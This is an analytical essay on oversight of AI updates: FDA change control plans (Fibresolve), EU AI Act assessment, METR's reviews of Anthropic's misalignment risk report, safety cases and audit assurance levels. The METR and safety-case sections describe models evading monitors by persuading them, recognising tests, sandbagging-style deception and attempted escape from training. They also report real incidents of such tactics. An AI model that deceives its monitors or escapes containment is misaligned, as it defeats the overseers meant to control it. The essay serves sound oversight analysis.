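The FDA must authorise most moderate-risk and high-risk medical devices before they go on sale. Most AI devices use a route called 510(k), in which the company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. A new kind of device uses the De Novo route. Under either route, a later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally needs a new submission.

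A change control plan lets the company submit such changes in advance, along with the device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025, a plan has three parts:

- a description of each planned change and how the device should perform after it;
- a protocol setting out the data, the retraining method, the tests and the results that count as a pass;
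- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the tests control the risks.

The FDA has to be satisfied about every change in the plan, so it recommends that the plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without asking again, provided it follows the protocol. It records the results and should tell users what has changed. If a company departs from the plan, it may be selling the device illegally, and the FDA can seize the device or seek an injunction.

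The guidance includes invented examples of changes inside and outside a plan:

| Device | Inside the plan | Outside the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for intensive-care patients who become unstable | Retraining that cuts false alarms and keeps sensitivity within a set margin of the original | Predicting instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion software for clinicians | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet the agreed specification | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
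| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition, tested as agreed | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |

In the ventilator example, the FDA has authorised the change, but the company still needs a new submission because it cannot follow the agreed test. This requirement stops a company from switching to an easier test when an update does poorly on the original one. However, the FDA doesn't review each result before the company releases the update. A company that altered a test, as Celotex did with its cladding wall, might go undetected until an inspector examined its records.

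### One device and its update

Fibresolve, made by Imvaria, analyses CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. It reports either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive", and doctors consider the result with other evidence before deciding whether to do invasive tests such as a biopsy. Imvaria applied for authorisation in June 2022 and received it in 2024.

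Imvaria had tested Fibresolve on 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF. Its sensitivity, the share of IPF patients it flagged, was 41%. Its specificity, the share of other patients it left unflagged, was 87%. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* criticised the targets Imvaria had set, both of which favoured the software. The company compared Fibresolve's sensitivity with that of an expert panel, which followed strict criteria and caught only 13% of the IPF cases. It compared specificity with a fixed 80%, although the same experts had scored 96%.

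The FDA nevertheless found a "small probable benefit", partly because IPF is so hard to diagnose. It noted that the scans dated from 2005 to 2018 and might not represent modern equipment, so it required a further study after the device went on sale. A regulator can thus grant prior approval on imperfect evidence, on the condition that the company collects more.

On 7 November 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared Fibresolve again, this time with a change control plan. The plan allows a new model architecture, new training data, and extra inputs alongside the scan. Imvaria must test each update to the same statistical standards as the original and show that it performs no more than a set margin worse than the previous version.

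Imvaria's first reported update, version 2, also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the software runs version 1 instead. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tests both versions on the original 300 patients. Imvaria's chief executive is a co-author.

| Measure | Acceptance limit | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change, with 95% interval |
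|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 30%, and less than 10 points worse | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | Above 80%, and less than 10 points worse | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The 10-point limit applies to the pessimistic end of the interval, which for sensitivity is a loss of 1.2 points, so version 2 passed comfortably. It classified six more patients correctly than version 1. That difference could be luck, but the plan required only that version 2 not be materially worse.

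The plan covers changes to how Fibresolve makes its existing diagnosis, so Imvaria would need a new submission for a version that looked for a different lung disease.

The test of version 2 used the same old scans that had worried the FDA, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that it was not an independent validation. Reusing test patients also lets a company pick the variant that happens to score best on them, much as an AI developer can pick the highest of several leaderboard scores. On the 137 thin-slice scans, the kind Fibresolve is authorised to analyse, version 2's specificity was 84.5%, with an interval from 76.0% to 90.4%, so its true specificity could be below 80% on the scans that matter most.

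The 10-point margin is also generous for a device that catches only 41% of cases, since a 10-point drop would mean missing about a quarter of the patients it used to catch. If Imvaria compares each update only with the one before, small losses could add up until performance reached the fixed limits of 30% and 80%. The FDA's intensive-care example avoids this by comparing every update with the original device. An AI developer that updates its model every few weeks would need the same safeguard.

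### Few plans and thin monitoring

Most AI devices have no change control plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. The consultancy Innolitics did its own count for 2025 and reported 10% in its *2025 Year in Review*. The two counts may have used different methods, so they don't establish a decline. Dabek and colleagues also found that most companies did not use plans between 2023 and 2025, and called this a "missed opportunity", according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI enabled devices*.

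The low numbers may partly reflect how new the system is, since the FDA finalised its guidance only in December 2024. But a company can list only the changes it foresees. If makers of single-purpose devices find it difficult to foresee changes, AI developers would find it much harder.

Monitoring after approval is weak too. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices authorised by August 2024, of which 43 had been recalled. They searched the FDA's adverse event database and safety notices from 18 European countries, and found nothing for 826 of the devices. Yet 22 of those 826 had been recalled, just over half of the recalled devices, so a lack of reports in these sources is poor evidence that a device works.

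*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* questions whether the FDA's database of reported device problems, designed for devices of every kind, captures the problems typical of AI. A nurse will notice a broken pump, but if a diagnostic tool starts missing 5% more cases, each miss may look like an ordinary medical error and go unreported. To detect the change, someone has to compare the tool's answers with what the patients turned out to have.

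Better evidence before sale might help. Ren and colleagues found that companies had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one, but the gap was much smaller and quite uncertain after the researchers adjusted for other differences. Even a clinical study may measure only the software's accuracy. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) found that only three of 1,357 cleared AI devices had been tested on patient outcomes.

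The FDA can require monitoring for particular devices, as it did for Fibresolve. *From Bench to Bedside* reports that the agency's 2025 draft guidance also discusses plans for detecting changes in the data a device receives. FDA guidance doesn't bind companies, however. Change control plans need good monitoring because they let companies release updates that no outsider has checked.

### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

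The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by use. "High-risk" systems include those for choosing job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness, and safety components in regulated products such as lifts. The company that develops a high-risk system or puts its name on it, which the Act calls the "provider", must complete a conformity assessment before selling the system. The assessment must show that the system meets requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security.

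The AI Act's procedure comes from the same family of EU product laws as CE marking for construction products. Legislators set general requirements, standards bodies fill in the technical detail, and the company signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. An AI provider's declaration promises more than a construction manufacturer's, because it states that the system meets the Act's requirements, whereas the manufacturer declares only how its product performs.

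Under Article 43 of the Act as adopted in 2024, the kind of system determines who carries out the assessment:

- For most listed uses, including recruitment, education and credit, the provider assesses itself.
- For biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, the provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied official standards or specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has designated for the task.
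- For AI in a regulated product, the provider follows that product's own law, which may require a notified body.

Self-assessment relies heavily on standards because the Act itself requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but those standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. Without the others, a company that sells a recruitment tool has to decide for itself what level of accuracy is appropriate and then judge whether its tool meets it.

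### Planned changes and substantial modifications

A provider has to repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning after sale are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in its technical documentation.

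Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and its documentation says the software will retrain every month on new applications, within stated limits for accuracy and bias. The monthly retraining needs no new assessment. But if the company starts selling the software to decide which employees to dismiss, it must assess the system again because the purpose has changed. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a business takes on the provider's obligations if it substantially modifies someone else's system or puts it to a high-risk use.

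This resembles the FDA's plan, but the FDA reviews the planned changes and can refuse them, whereas under the AI Act a provider that assesses itself also approves its own plan. Such a provider could describe future changes so broadly that almost nothing would count as a substantial modification. An authority could challenge the description later, but by then people would be using the system. The FDA's preference for a few specific, testable changes would be a useful addition to the European rule.

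### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model such as GPT-6 Astra to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The model is not itself a high-risk system under the Act, and the developer doesn't have to carry out a conformity assessment or apply a CE mark to it.

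More duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Their developers must evaluate the models, including by attacking them as a malicious user would, and reduce serious risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. None of these duties requires approval before release, but the Commission can investigate a model and, where necessary, restrict or withdraw it. In most cases, therefore, the Commission has to justify intervening.

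The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet these duties. Its safety chapter covers dangers including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A company that signs it agrees to define measurable levels of risk, decide in advance which are acceptable, and leave a safety margin. It normally has to use independent evaluators as well as its own, and send the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release.

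The Code also requires a company to update its report before releasing any change to a model that materially undermines its earlier case for accepting the risks. For its most capable models, the company must normally provide an updated report at least every six months. But the company makes the first judgement about whether a change is material, as Kingspan did when it changed K15's foil.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. The Commission presents the Code as comparable to official standards, but only harmonised standards create a legal presumption that a company has complied, according to the European Parliament briefing. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked anyone to write such standards for general-purpose models.

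The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were missing:

| Rules | Original date | Date now | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | Yes |
| Enforcement of those duties, including fines | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | Yes |
| High-risk systems in the Act's list of uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | No |
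| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | No |

The rules for the most capable models already apply, but nobody has yet had to complete a high-risk conformity assessment under the Act. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the requirements on high-risk systems excessive and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly gave the EU more time. Because of the delay, there is also no evidence yet of how providers will use the exemption for planned changes.

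### What carries over to general-purpose models

Fibresolve is used only to help doctors diagnose IPF. Doctors eventually learn from biopsies and follow-up which patients had the disease, so Imvaria can check the software's answers. Its plan for updating the software allows three kinds of change. A general-purpose model often has no defined use, and people ask it for legal advice, computer code and comfort. It also often has no agreed measure of success and no limit on what an update might alter. Assessments of the worst risks, such as help with a biological weapon, are hard to check against real outcomes because everyone hopes those outcomes never happen.

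Updates are the hardest part to fit into a plan. In the FDA's intensive-care example, retraining gave the alarm an unexpected ability to predict instability. The company needed a new submission because it wanted to advertise that ability, and it could presumably have left the feature out. An AI developer can't keep a new ability out of use by leaving it off the label, because users will find it. The FDA sees some of this difficulty in medicine, and warns in its slides on generative AI that the technology may raise new questions of safety, in which case a product may need the longer De Novo route (FDA).

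A fixed set of test cases is also less reliable for a general-purpose model than for Fibresolve, because a chat model may detect a test and change its behaviour. There is no reason to expect Fibresolve to process a test scan differently from any other scan.

A regulator could approve a plan for changes affecting one claim, without approving the whole model. Suppose an AI developer states that its biology filter blocks 98% of a defined collection of dangerous requests. The plan might allow the company to retrain the filter or reword the model's instructions, provided the percentage blocked stays within one point of the first approved version's result or above it, and the new version doesn't block many more harmless requests. The plan would not cover new model weights, new tools or a new group of customers.

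The company can work out in advance how large a test it needs. If p is the expected success rate and d is the margin, the number of requests for each version is roughly

n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.645 + 0.84)² / d²

The constants give a 5% chance of passing a filter that is worse by the full margin, and an 80% chance of passing one that hasn't changed. With p = 0.98 and d = 0.01, n is about 2,400, and a test of that size is easy to automate. Shrinking the margin to 0.1 percentage points raises n to about 240,000. Like the rule of three, the formula assumes independent requests.

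Such a plan would improve on current practice even without prior approval. It would set the failing score before the test. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had not done this for its biological threshold. An outside body could keep some of the requests secret so the company couldn't tune its filter to them. The company could also keep the approved filter ready as a fallback, as Imvaria does with version 1.

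But a model can satisfy a set of bounded claims and still be unsafe. A filter can pass every agreed test while the model behind it learns to deceive its users, and no plan for the filter would reveal that.

A regulator could also limit what a model is used for. A company that builds a recruitment tool on a general-purpose model has a defined task and can measure its errors, so the EU's high-risk rules suit it reasonably well. But the company depends on an AI developer that may change the model without warning, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. It therefore needs a contract that lets it stay on the version it tested and gives it enough notice to test the replacement before the developer withdraws the old version.

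## METR's review of Anthropic and proposals for AI audits

Unlike the FDA, which can refuse a medical device if the evidence is poor, outsiders who check AI developers can't refuse anything, and they usually see only what the company agrees to show them. On 20 October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, published its review of one of Anthropic's broadest safety claims, that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of 15 July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low but called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

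### Anthropic's argument

The claim comes from the risk report that Anthropic published in August. Its section on misalignment mainly concerns Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, "Model 2", which Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall. In plain words, Anthropic argued that:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the skill to do harm without anyone noticing.
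2. The misalignment Anthropic knows about should cause little harm.
3. Severe misalignment that runs through a model's behaviour generally, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. Severe misalignment that appears only in particular situations might have escaped notice, but its expected harm is low.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment, or from misalignment limited to particular situations.
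6. Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from hidden misalignment of the general kind.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways a catastrophe could happen.
8. The risk that somebody has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

Much of this is a defence in two parts. The models probably won't attempt anything catastrophic, and if one did, it would probably lack the skill or be stopped by a safeguard. A critic therefore has to find weaknesses in both parts.

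Claim 3 has the most support. Anthropic cited its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, how it had trained these models, and its tests of their alignment. It said that two of these, the experiments and the training process, made hidden misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose a sceptic starts at even odds, and each of the four arguments cuts the odds of hidden misalignment to a quarter. If the arguments are independent, the final odds are 1 to 256, a probability of about 0.4%. If a model could defeat all four by recognising tests, together they are no stronger than one, and the probability is still 20%.

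Anthropic acknowledged something like this in its list of limitations. Models might recognise tests more often than it believed and might have stronger covert capabilities. Some misalignment limited to particular situations might be harder to find and more harmful than it expected. Even so, it thought the evidence might support its earlier rating of "very low".

It also asked Claude to review the risk assessment. Claude's review might catch errors in reasoning, but it can't provide independent assurance about Claude, because a misaligned model could have a reason to approve the report.

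### What METR saw and what it found

METR described its review as "relatively lightweight". The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included material missing from the public one. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic removed nothing and that none of their conclusions changed before publication. After Anthropic's feedback, they clarified some wording and improved the method of an experiment.

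The reviewers accepted that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have reliably detected a high risk.

*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, gives the reasons in detail. Anthropic had used a benchmark of covert capabilities to estimate whether a model could get around its monitoring. METR thought the benchmark was a poor substitute for testing this directly. For example, it missed the tactic of persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. Models later used such tactics in real incidents. This weakens claim 1, because a model with a low benchmark score might still be good at persuading a monitor.

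The incidents also included a case of severe misalignment limited to a particular situation, which Anthropic had argued was unlikely. METR thought this cast doubt on the whole argument that such cases would be rare. The incident shows that Anthropic's reasoning had not ruled out such a case, though one incident doesn't prove that the expected harm is high.

METR's third reason came from examples of worrying behaviour and of how Anthropic's monitoring responded, which Anthropic had removed from the public report. After reading them, METR concluded that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. It also raised its estimate of the risk that a model could sabotage safety research in two of the ways Anthropic had considered. So a careful outsider who read only the public report would probably have been too reassured.

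METR recommended that Anthropic publish four of the missing pieces of information. It also wanted the company to test its whole monitoring system by having people play the attacker and look for ways through it. Finally, it wanted Anthropic to add to its list of dangers the possibility that AI could corrupt the company's own decisions about safety.

Anthropic's clearest response was to give METR better access. On 15 October, five days before the review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The access addresses the complaint that METR had to rely on one document, but it doesn't fix the benchmark or strengthen the monitoring. Anthropic also deserves credit for letting such a critical review appear uncut.

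### A true conclusion with weak evidence

METR's verdict is consistent, because a conclusion can be correct even when the test behind it provides almost no evidence. A doctor who forgets to switch on the X-ray machine and reports no broken bones will usually be right, because most patients have none, but the patient learns almost nothing from the report.

Bayes' rule makes the difference explicit:

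odds after the report = odds before × (chance of a reassuring report if the risk is low ÷ chance of one if the risk is high)

Suppose an outsider is already 90% confident that the risk is low, just because current models have limited abilities. The company's method would produce a reassuring report 95% of the time if the risk were low and 80% of the time if it were high. Because the report is almost as likely either way, it raises the outsider's confidence only to about 91%. If a stricter method were also reassuring 95% of the time when the risk was low, but only 10% of the time when it was high, its report would raise confidence to almost 99%. These numbers are invented, but the first case is close to METR's complaint.

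METR drew this distinction even more clearly in an earlier review. In February, Anthropic had claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its evidence included a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found the sample too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It agreed only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

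The distinction matters for the burden of proof. An authority that had to show grounds for a ban would get little help from METR's October review, because METR thought the risk was low. But the review would be a serious problem for Anthropic if the company had a duty to substantiate its claims.

The conclusion may also go out of date quickly. If the risk is low because the models are weak, each more capable model removes some of the reason to think the risk is low. Effective safeguards would have been a more durable reason, though a stronger model might defeat them too.

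In November, METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was based on much greater access, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic uses as an early warning. If a company reports only that risk is "low", readers can't tell how close it may be to its own warning threshold.

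### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that something is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants. The main claim rests on smaller claims, each with its own evidence, so a reviewer can see which ones would make the whole argument fail if they were wrong.

Anthropic's eight claims follow this pattern. The company practised it in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk from the models Anthropic had deployed that summer. The company published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

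After OpenAI paused some of its training over safety incidents, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". OpenAI admitted that matching the rigour of aviation would be hard because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

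On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases into the company's procedures and required one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

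Part of a safety case for one training run might look like this, as an illustration:

- **Main claim:** the model can't cause serious harm over the internet during training.
- **Supporting claim:** the training computers have no route to the internet. *Evidence:* the network design, and repeated attempts by strong models to escape.
- **Supporting claim:** monitoring would notice if a model found a route. *Evidence:* the share of staged escapes that the monitor caught.
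- **Supporting claim:** the company could stop the model before it did serious harm. *Evidence:* timed shutdowns, and an estimate of what the model could do in the meantime.

The 35-second limit supports only part of the last claim, because it starts when a person or program gives the order and so excludes the time needed to notice the problem. A critic could also ask what a very fast model can do in 35 seconds. These objections are much easier to raise when the company has written out its argument than when it has merely promised "strong containment".

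A well-organized argument can still rest on bad evidence, as METR found with Anthropic's benchmark. Under OpenAI's procedure, OpenAI writes the case and, unless it gives outsiders a say, also decides whether the case is good enough.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, raises a more basic doubt in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that the claims companies make about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and that no company has made a set of public claims that covers all the important questions. She wants outside investigators to spend less time proving or disproving safety cases and more time producing evidence as scientists do, by forming hypotheses about how a model might cause harm and looking for creative ways to test them.

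She is right about the broadest claims, since nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Her point applies less to the claims about filters, shutdown times and refusal rates that make up the lower parts of a safety case. An auditor can check those claims now, and some will turn out to be false.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a system for such audits. It defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of an AI developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would see confidential information. Several of the authors work for organisations that already evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and might benefit from the demand such a system would create.

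They want auditors to examine the company as well as the model, partly because a model can cause harm before anyone outside the company uses it. In its own risk report, Anthropic treats a catastrophe from customers' use as unlikely compared with one from use inside the company, so an auditor who tested only released products would miss the source Anthropic considers more likely.

Because audits differ in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

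| Level | How the auditor works | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company; the best of current practice | A particular system appears to have certain properties, if the company's information is right | Yes; the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's word and looks at the company more broadly | Claims about the company's overall risks, with more support | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
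| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and covers the full range of systems, procedures and risks | Stronger conclusions about the whole company, but not that deception is impossible | No |
| AAL-4 | Verifies enough independently to withstand deception | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything that matters | No |

METR's October review covered company-wide risk, which is more than AAL-1 requires, but it relied on the company's own report, which is typical of AAL-1. METR's new access should bring it closer to AAL-2.

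The gap between AAL-2 and AAL-4 matters because a company can withhold a bad result, as Arconic did. An AAL-2 auditor would have a better chance of finding such a result but could not promise that none existed. If a government demanded that promise from AI auditors today, it would be demanding assurance that Brundage and colleagues say nobody can yet provide. They want companies and governments to pay for research into how to provide it and for early trials.

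### Findings that expire

Because AI products change often, an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and the conditions under which it is valid, and that a finding lapse automatically when an important assumption fails. They would combine occasional deep examinations of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, with reviews after major releases or incidents. Automated monitoring would cover whatever changes fastest.

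METR (2026) has also come to see regular assessments of a whole company as more promising than a single check when each model comes out. Such assessments can reveal that a company is slowly getting careless, but a customer can't learn from a January assessment whether a filter still works in March.

A company could publish a short record for a claim that specific. In the example below, the company, the product and all the results are invented.

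| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Example Chat 4.2 blocks at least 99% of the requests in the tester's collection, all of which ask for help in evading the checks on orders for synthetic DNA |
| Exact version | Weights with fingerprint 7c1e…; standing instructions of 20 November 2026; default settings |
| Safeguards | Biology filter 3.1 switched on; web search and other tools switched off |
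| Test | 3,000 requests, drawn at random from a secret collection of 20,000 and sent once each in new conversations; biologists checked every answer that was not a plain refusal |
| Result | 12 useful answers, a failure rate of 0.4% |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval from 0.2% to 0.7%, for this collection only |
| Contrary results | 35 failures in 3,000 with the earlier filter 3.0; 96 failures with no filter |
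| Tester | An outside laboratory, for a fee fixed before the test |
| Date | 1 December 2026 |
| Validity conditions | Same weights, instructions, settings and filter; no tools; requests in English; no known technique that reliably gets past the filter |
| Withdrawal rule | The claim lapses if a condition fails, if a monthly test of 3,000 new requests finds 20 or more failures, or on 1 June 2027. The company must remove it from all marketing within 24 hours |

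The company tested at 99.6% but claims only 99%, because the true rate for the whole collection could be as low as 99.3%. The limit is 20 failures because that is the lowest number at which the 95% interval extends past a 1% failure rate, so the laboratory could no longer be confident in the claim. If the true failure rate stayed at 0.4%, chance alone would produce 20 or more failures in about 2% of the monthly tests, or roughly once every four years, which seems acceptable. A product whose failure rate had risen to 2% would almost certainly fail the next test.

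The June date also has a practical reason. Every request the laboratory sends passes through the company's computers and stops being secret. By May the laboratory would have used 18,000 of its 20,000 requests and would need to write more.

The condition about known techniques is the hardest to apply, because somebody has to decide when a technique works "reliably". The laboratory should make that decision, because the company has a commercial interest in when the claim lapses.

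Existing summaries include some of these fields. In September, METR (2026) listed the evidence it used to assess Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, a completed questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and METR ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. A reader can see at once that most of the evidence came from Anthropic.

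### Who pays the auditor, and who chooses

Unlike construction certifiers, AI auditors have so far mostly not depended on fees from their clients, but that may soon change. METR assessed Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic directly pays another of its new evaluators, the consulting company Accenture. The two companies each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on testing and related work.

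Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. It would prefer that government or a fund with several contributors pay for evaluations, but neither source of funding exists yet. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but the employees whose jobs are funded by the Anthropic contract are in a weaker position, and they will write the findings.

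Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, and that people wait for a set period before moving between companies and auditors. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A pooled fund would be a good start, provided the companies paying into it couldn't withhold money from an auditor they disliked.

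Working unpaid does not remove METR's other ties to AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR.

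The October review is some evidence against the charge of friendliness. METR told the public that Anthropic's argument was inadequate and its monitoring weaker than it looked, even though Anthropic held a veto. Gyges has a stronger case about authority. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which officials work inside the largest banks. But a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, whose position depends on law, while METR works under a contract with the company it examines. The team also has only six people.

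Anthropic also chose METR. An AI developer that can choose among several auditors may come to favour the most lenient, even unintentionally. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to limit this. Having a public body assign the auditor would be a stronger remedy, but it would require more competent auditors than exist today. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, so the shortage could soon make it hard for developers to comply with the law.

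### Who may publish

According to 春夏冬, Anthropic now sorts evaluators into three tiers:

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What Anthropic considers necessary for a narrow question | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More than that | No approval needed, but Anthropic can remove information in agreed categories |
| 3 (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see, including training and safeguards in operation | As in tier 2 |

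Even in tier 3, METR can't see customer data or legally privileged material, and it normally can't see details of the models' architecture. Anthropic makes the final decision on whether a passage belongs to a category it may remove. METR can tell readers what access it had and whether it considered the removals justified.

A hard test of this compromise came within weeks. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

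Anthropic's reason is legitimate, because a detailed account of how a leading company speeds up its research could help its rivals and make the race faster. But without that account, readers must trust METR's judgement on the points where the evidence is hardest to interpret. Cotra wants auditors to publish as much evidence as possible partly to avoid this, since outsiders who can follow the reasoning can tell a tough investigator from a friendly one.

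One solution would be to give the full report to people who can act on it. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a shortened version and giving the full one to the company's board, its executives and sometimes a regulator. The regulator could then check whether a removed passage was a trade secret. Brundage and colleagues would also let companies correct factual errors but not influence conclusions. METR's summary on Mythos 5.1 shows why the line between correction and influence needs care, since Anthropic was able to review and edit the text before METR signed off on it.

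Auditors need more than long access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, who said that expertise and repeatable tests also matter. A second auditor could repeat the test in the illustrative record, but not six people's impressions of a company.

### Who checks the auditor, and the British roadmap

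Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American nonprofit that oversees the auditors of public companies. This body could punish poor auditors, for example by revoking their accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. A separate programme would accredit auditors at several levels and in different specialities.

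Such a body should repeat some of the auditors' work from the original evidence, including evidence the public can't see, so that it doesn't rely on their candour the way UKAS relied on the BBA's.

In September 2025 the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, a plan for the whole market in checking AI systems, including ordinary business software. The government supported that market largely for economic reasons. It expected companies to adopt AI more readily if somebody independent could tell them which systems to trust.

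The department considered several ways to improve the quality of assurance and decided to begin with the people who provide it. It planned to bring together professional bodies and other experts to write a voluntary code of ethics, set out the skills an assurer needs and work towards professional certification. It judged that schemes to certify assurance methods or accredit assurance firms were premature, because the technical standards they need were still developing. It also promised an £11 million fund for new methods of assurance.

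The same reasoning counts even more strongly against a general certificate for AI systems. A certifier needs a requirement to test against, and nobody has agreed on what a "safe" general-purpose model must do. A certificate issued too early might also reassure buyers more than the evidence justified, much as BBA certificates did. However, buyers are already making decisions, and without a certificate many will rely on the AI developer's own advertising.

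The roadmap and *Frontier AI Auditing* are compatible on most points. Both would develop competent auditors before relying on their verdicts, and both call for better access to information. They differ mainly on enforcement. An honest assurer can learn what to do from a voluntary code, but the code can't make an AI developer open its records or stop it from choosing a lenient assurer. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes adding oversight with sanctions and having governments require audits when they buy AI for sensitive work. Some in the industry also support firmer rules. OpenAI has backed two California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors.

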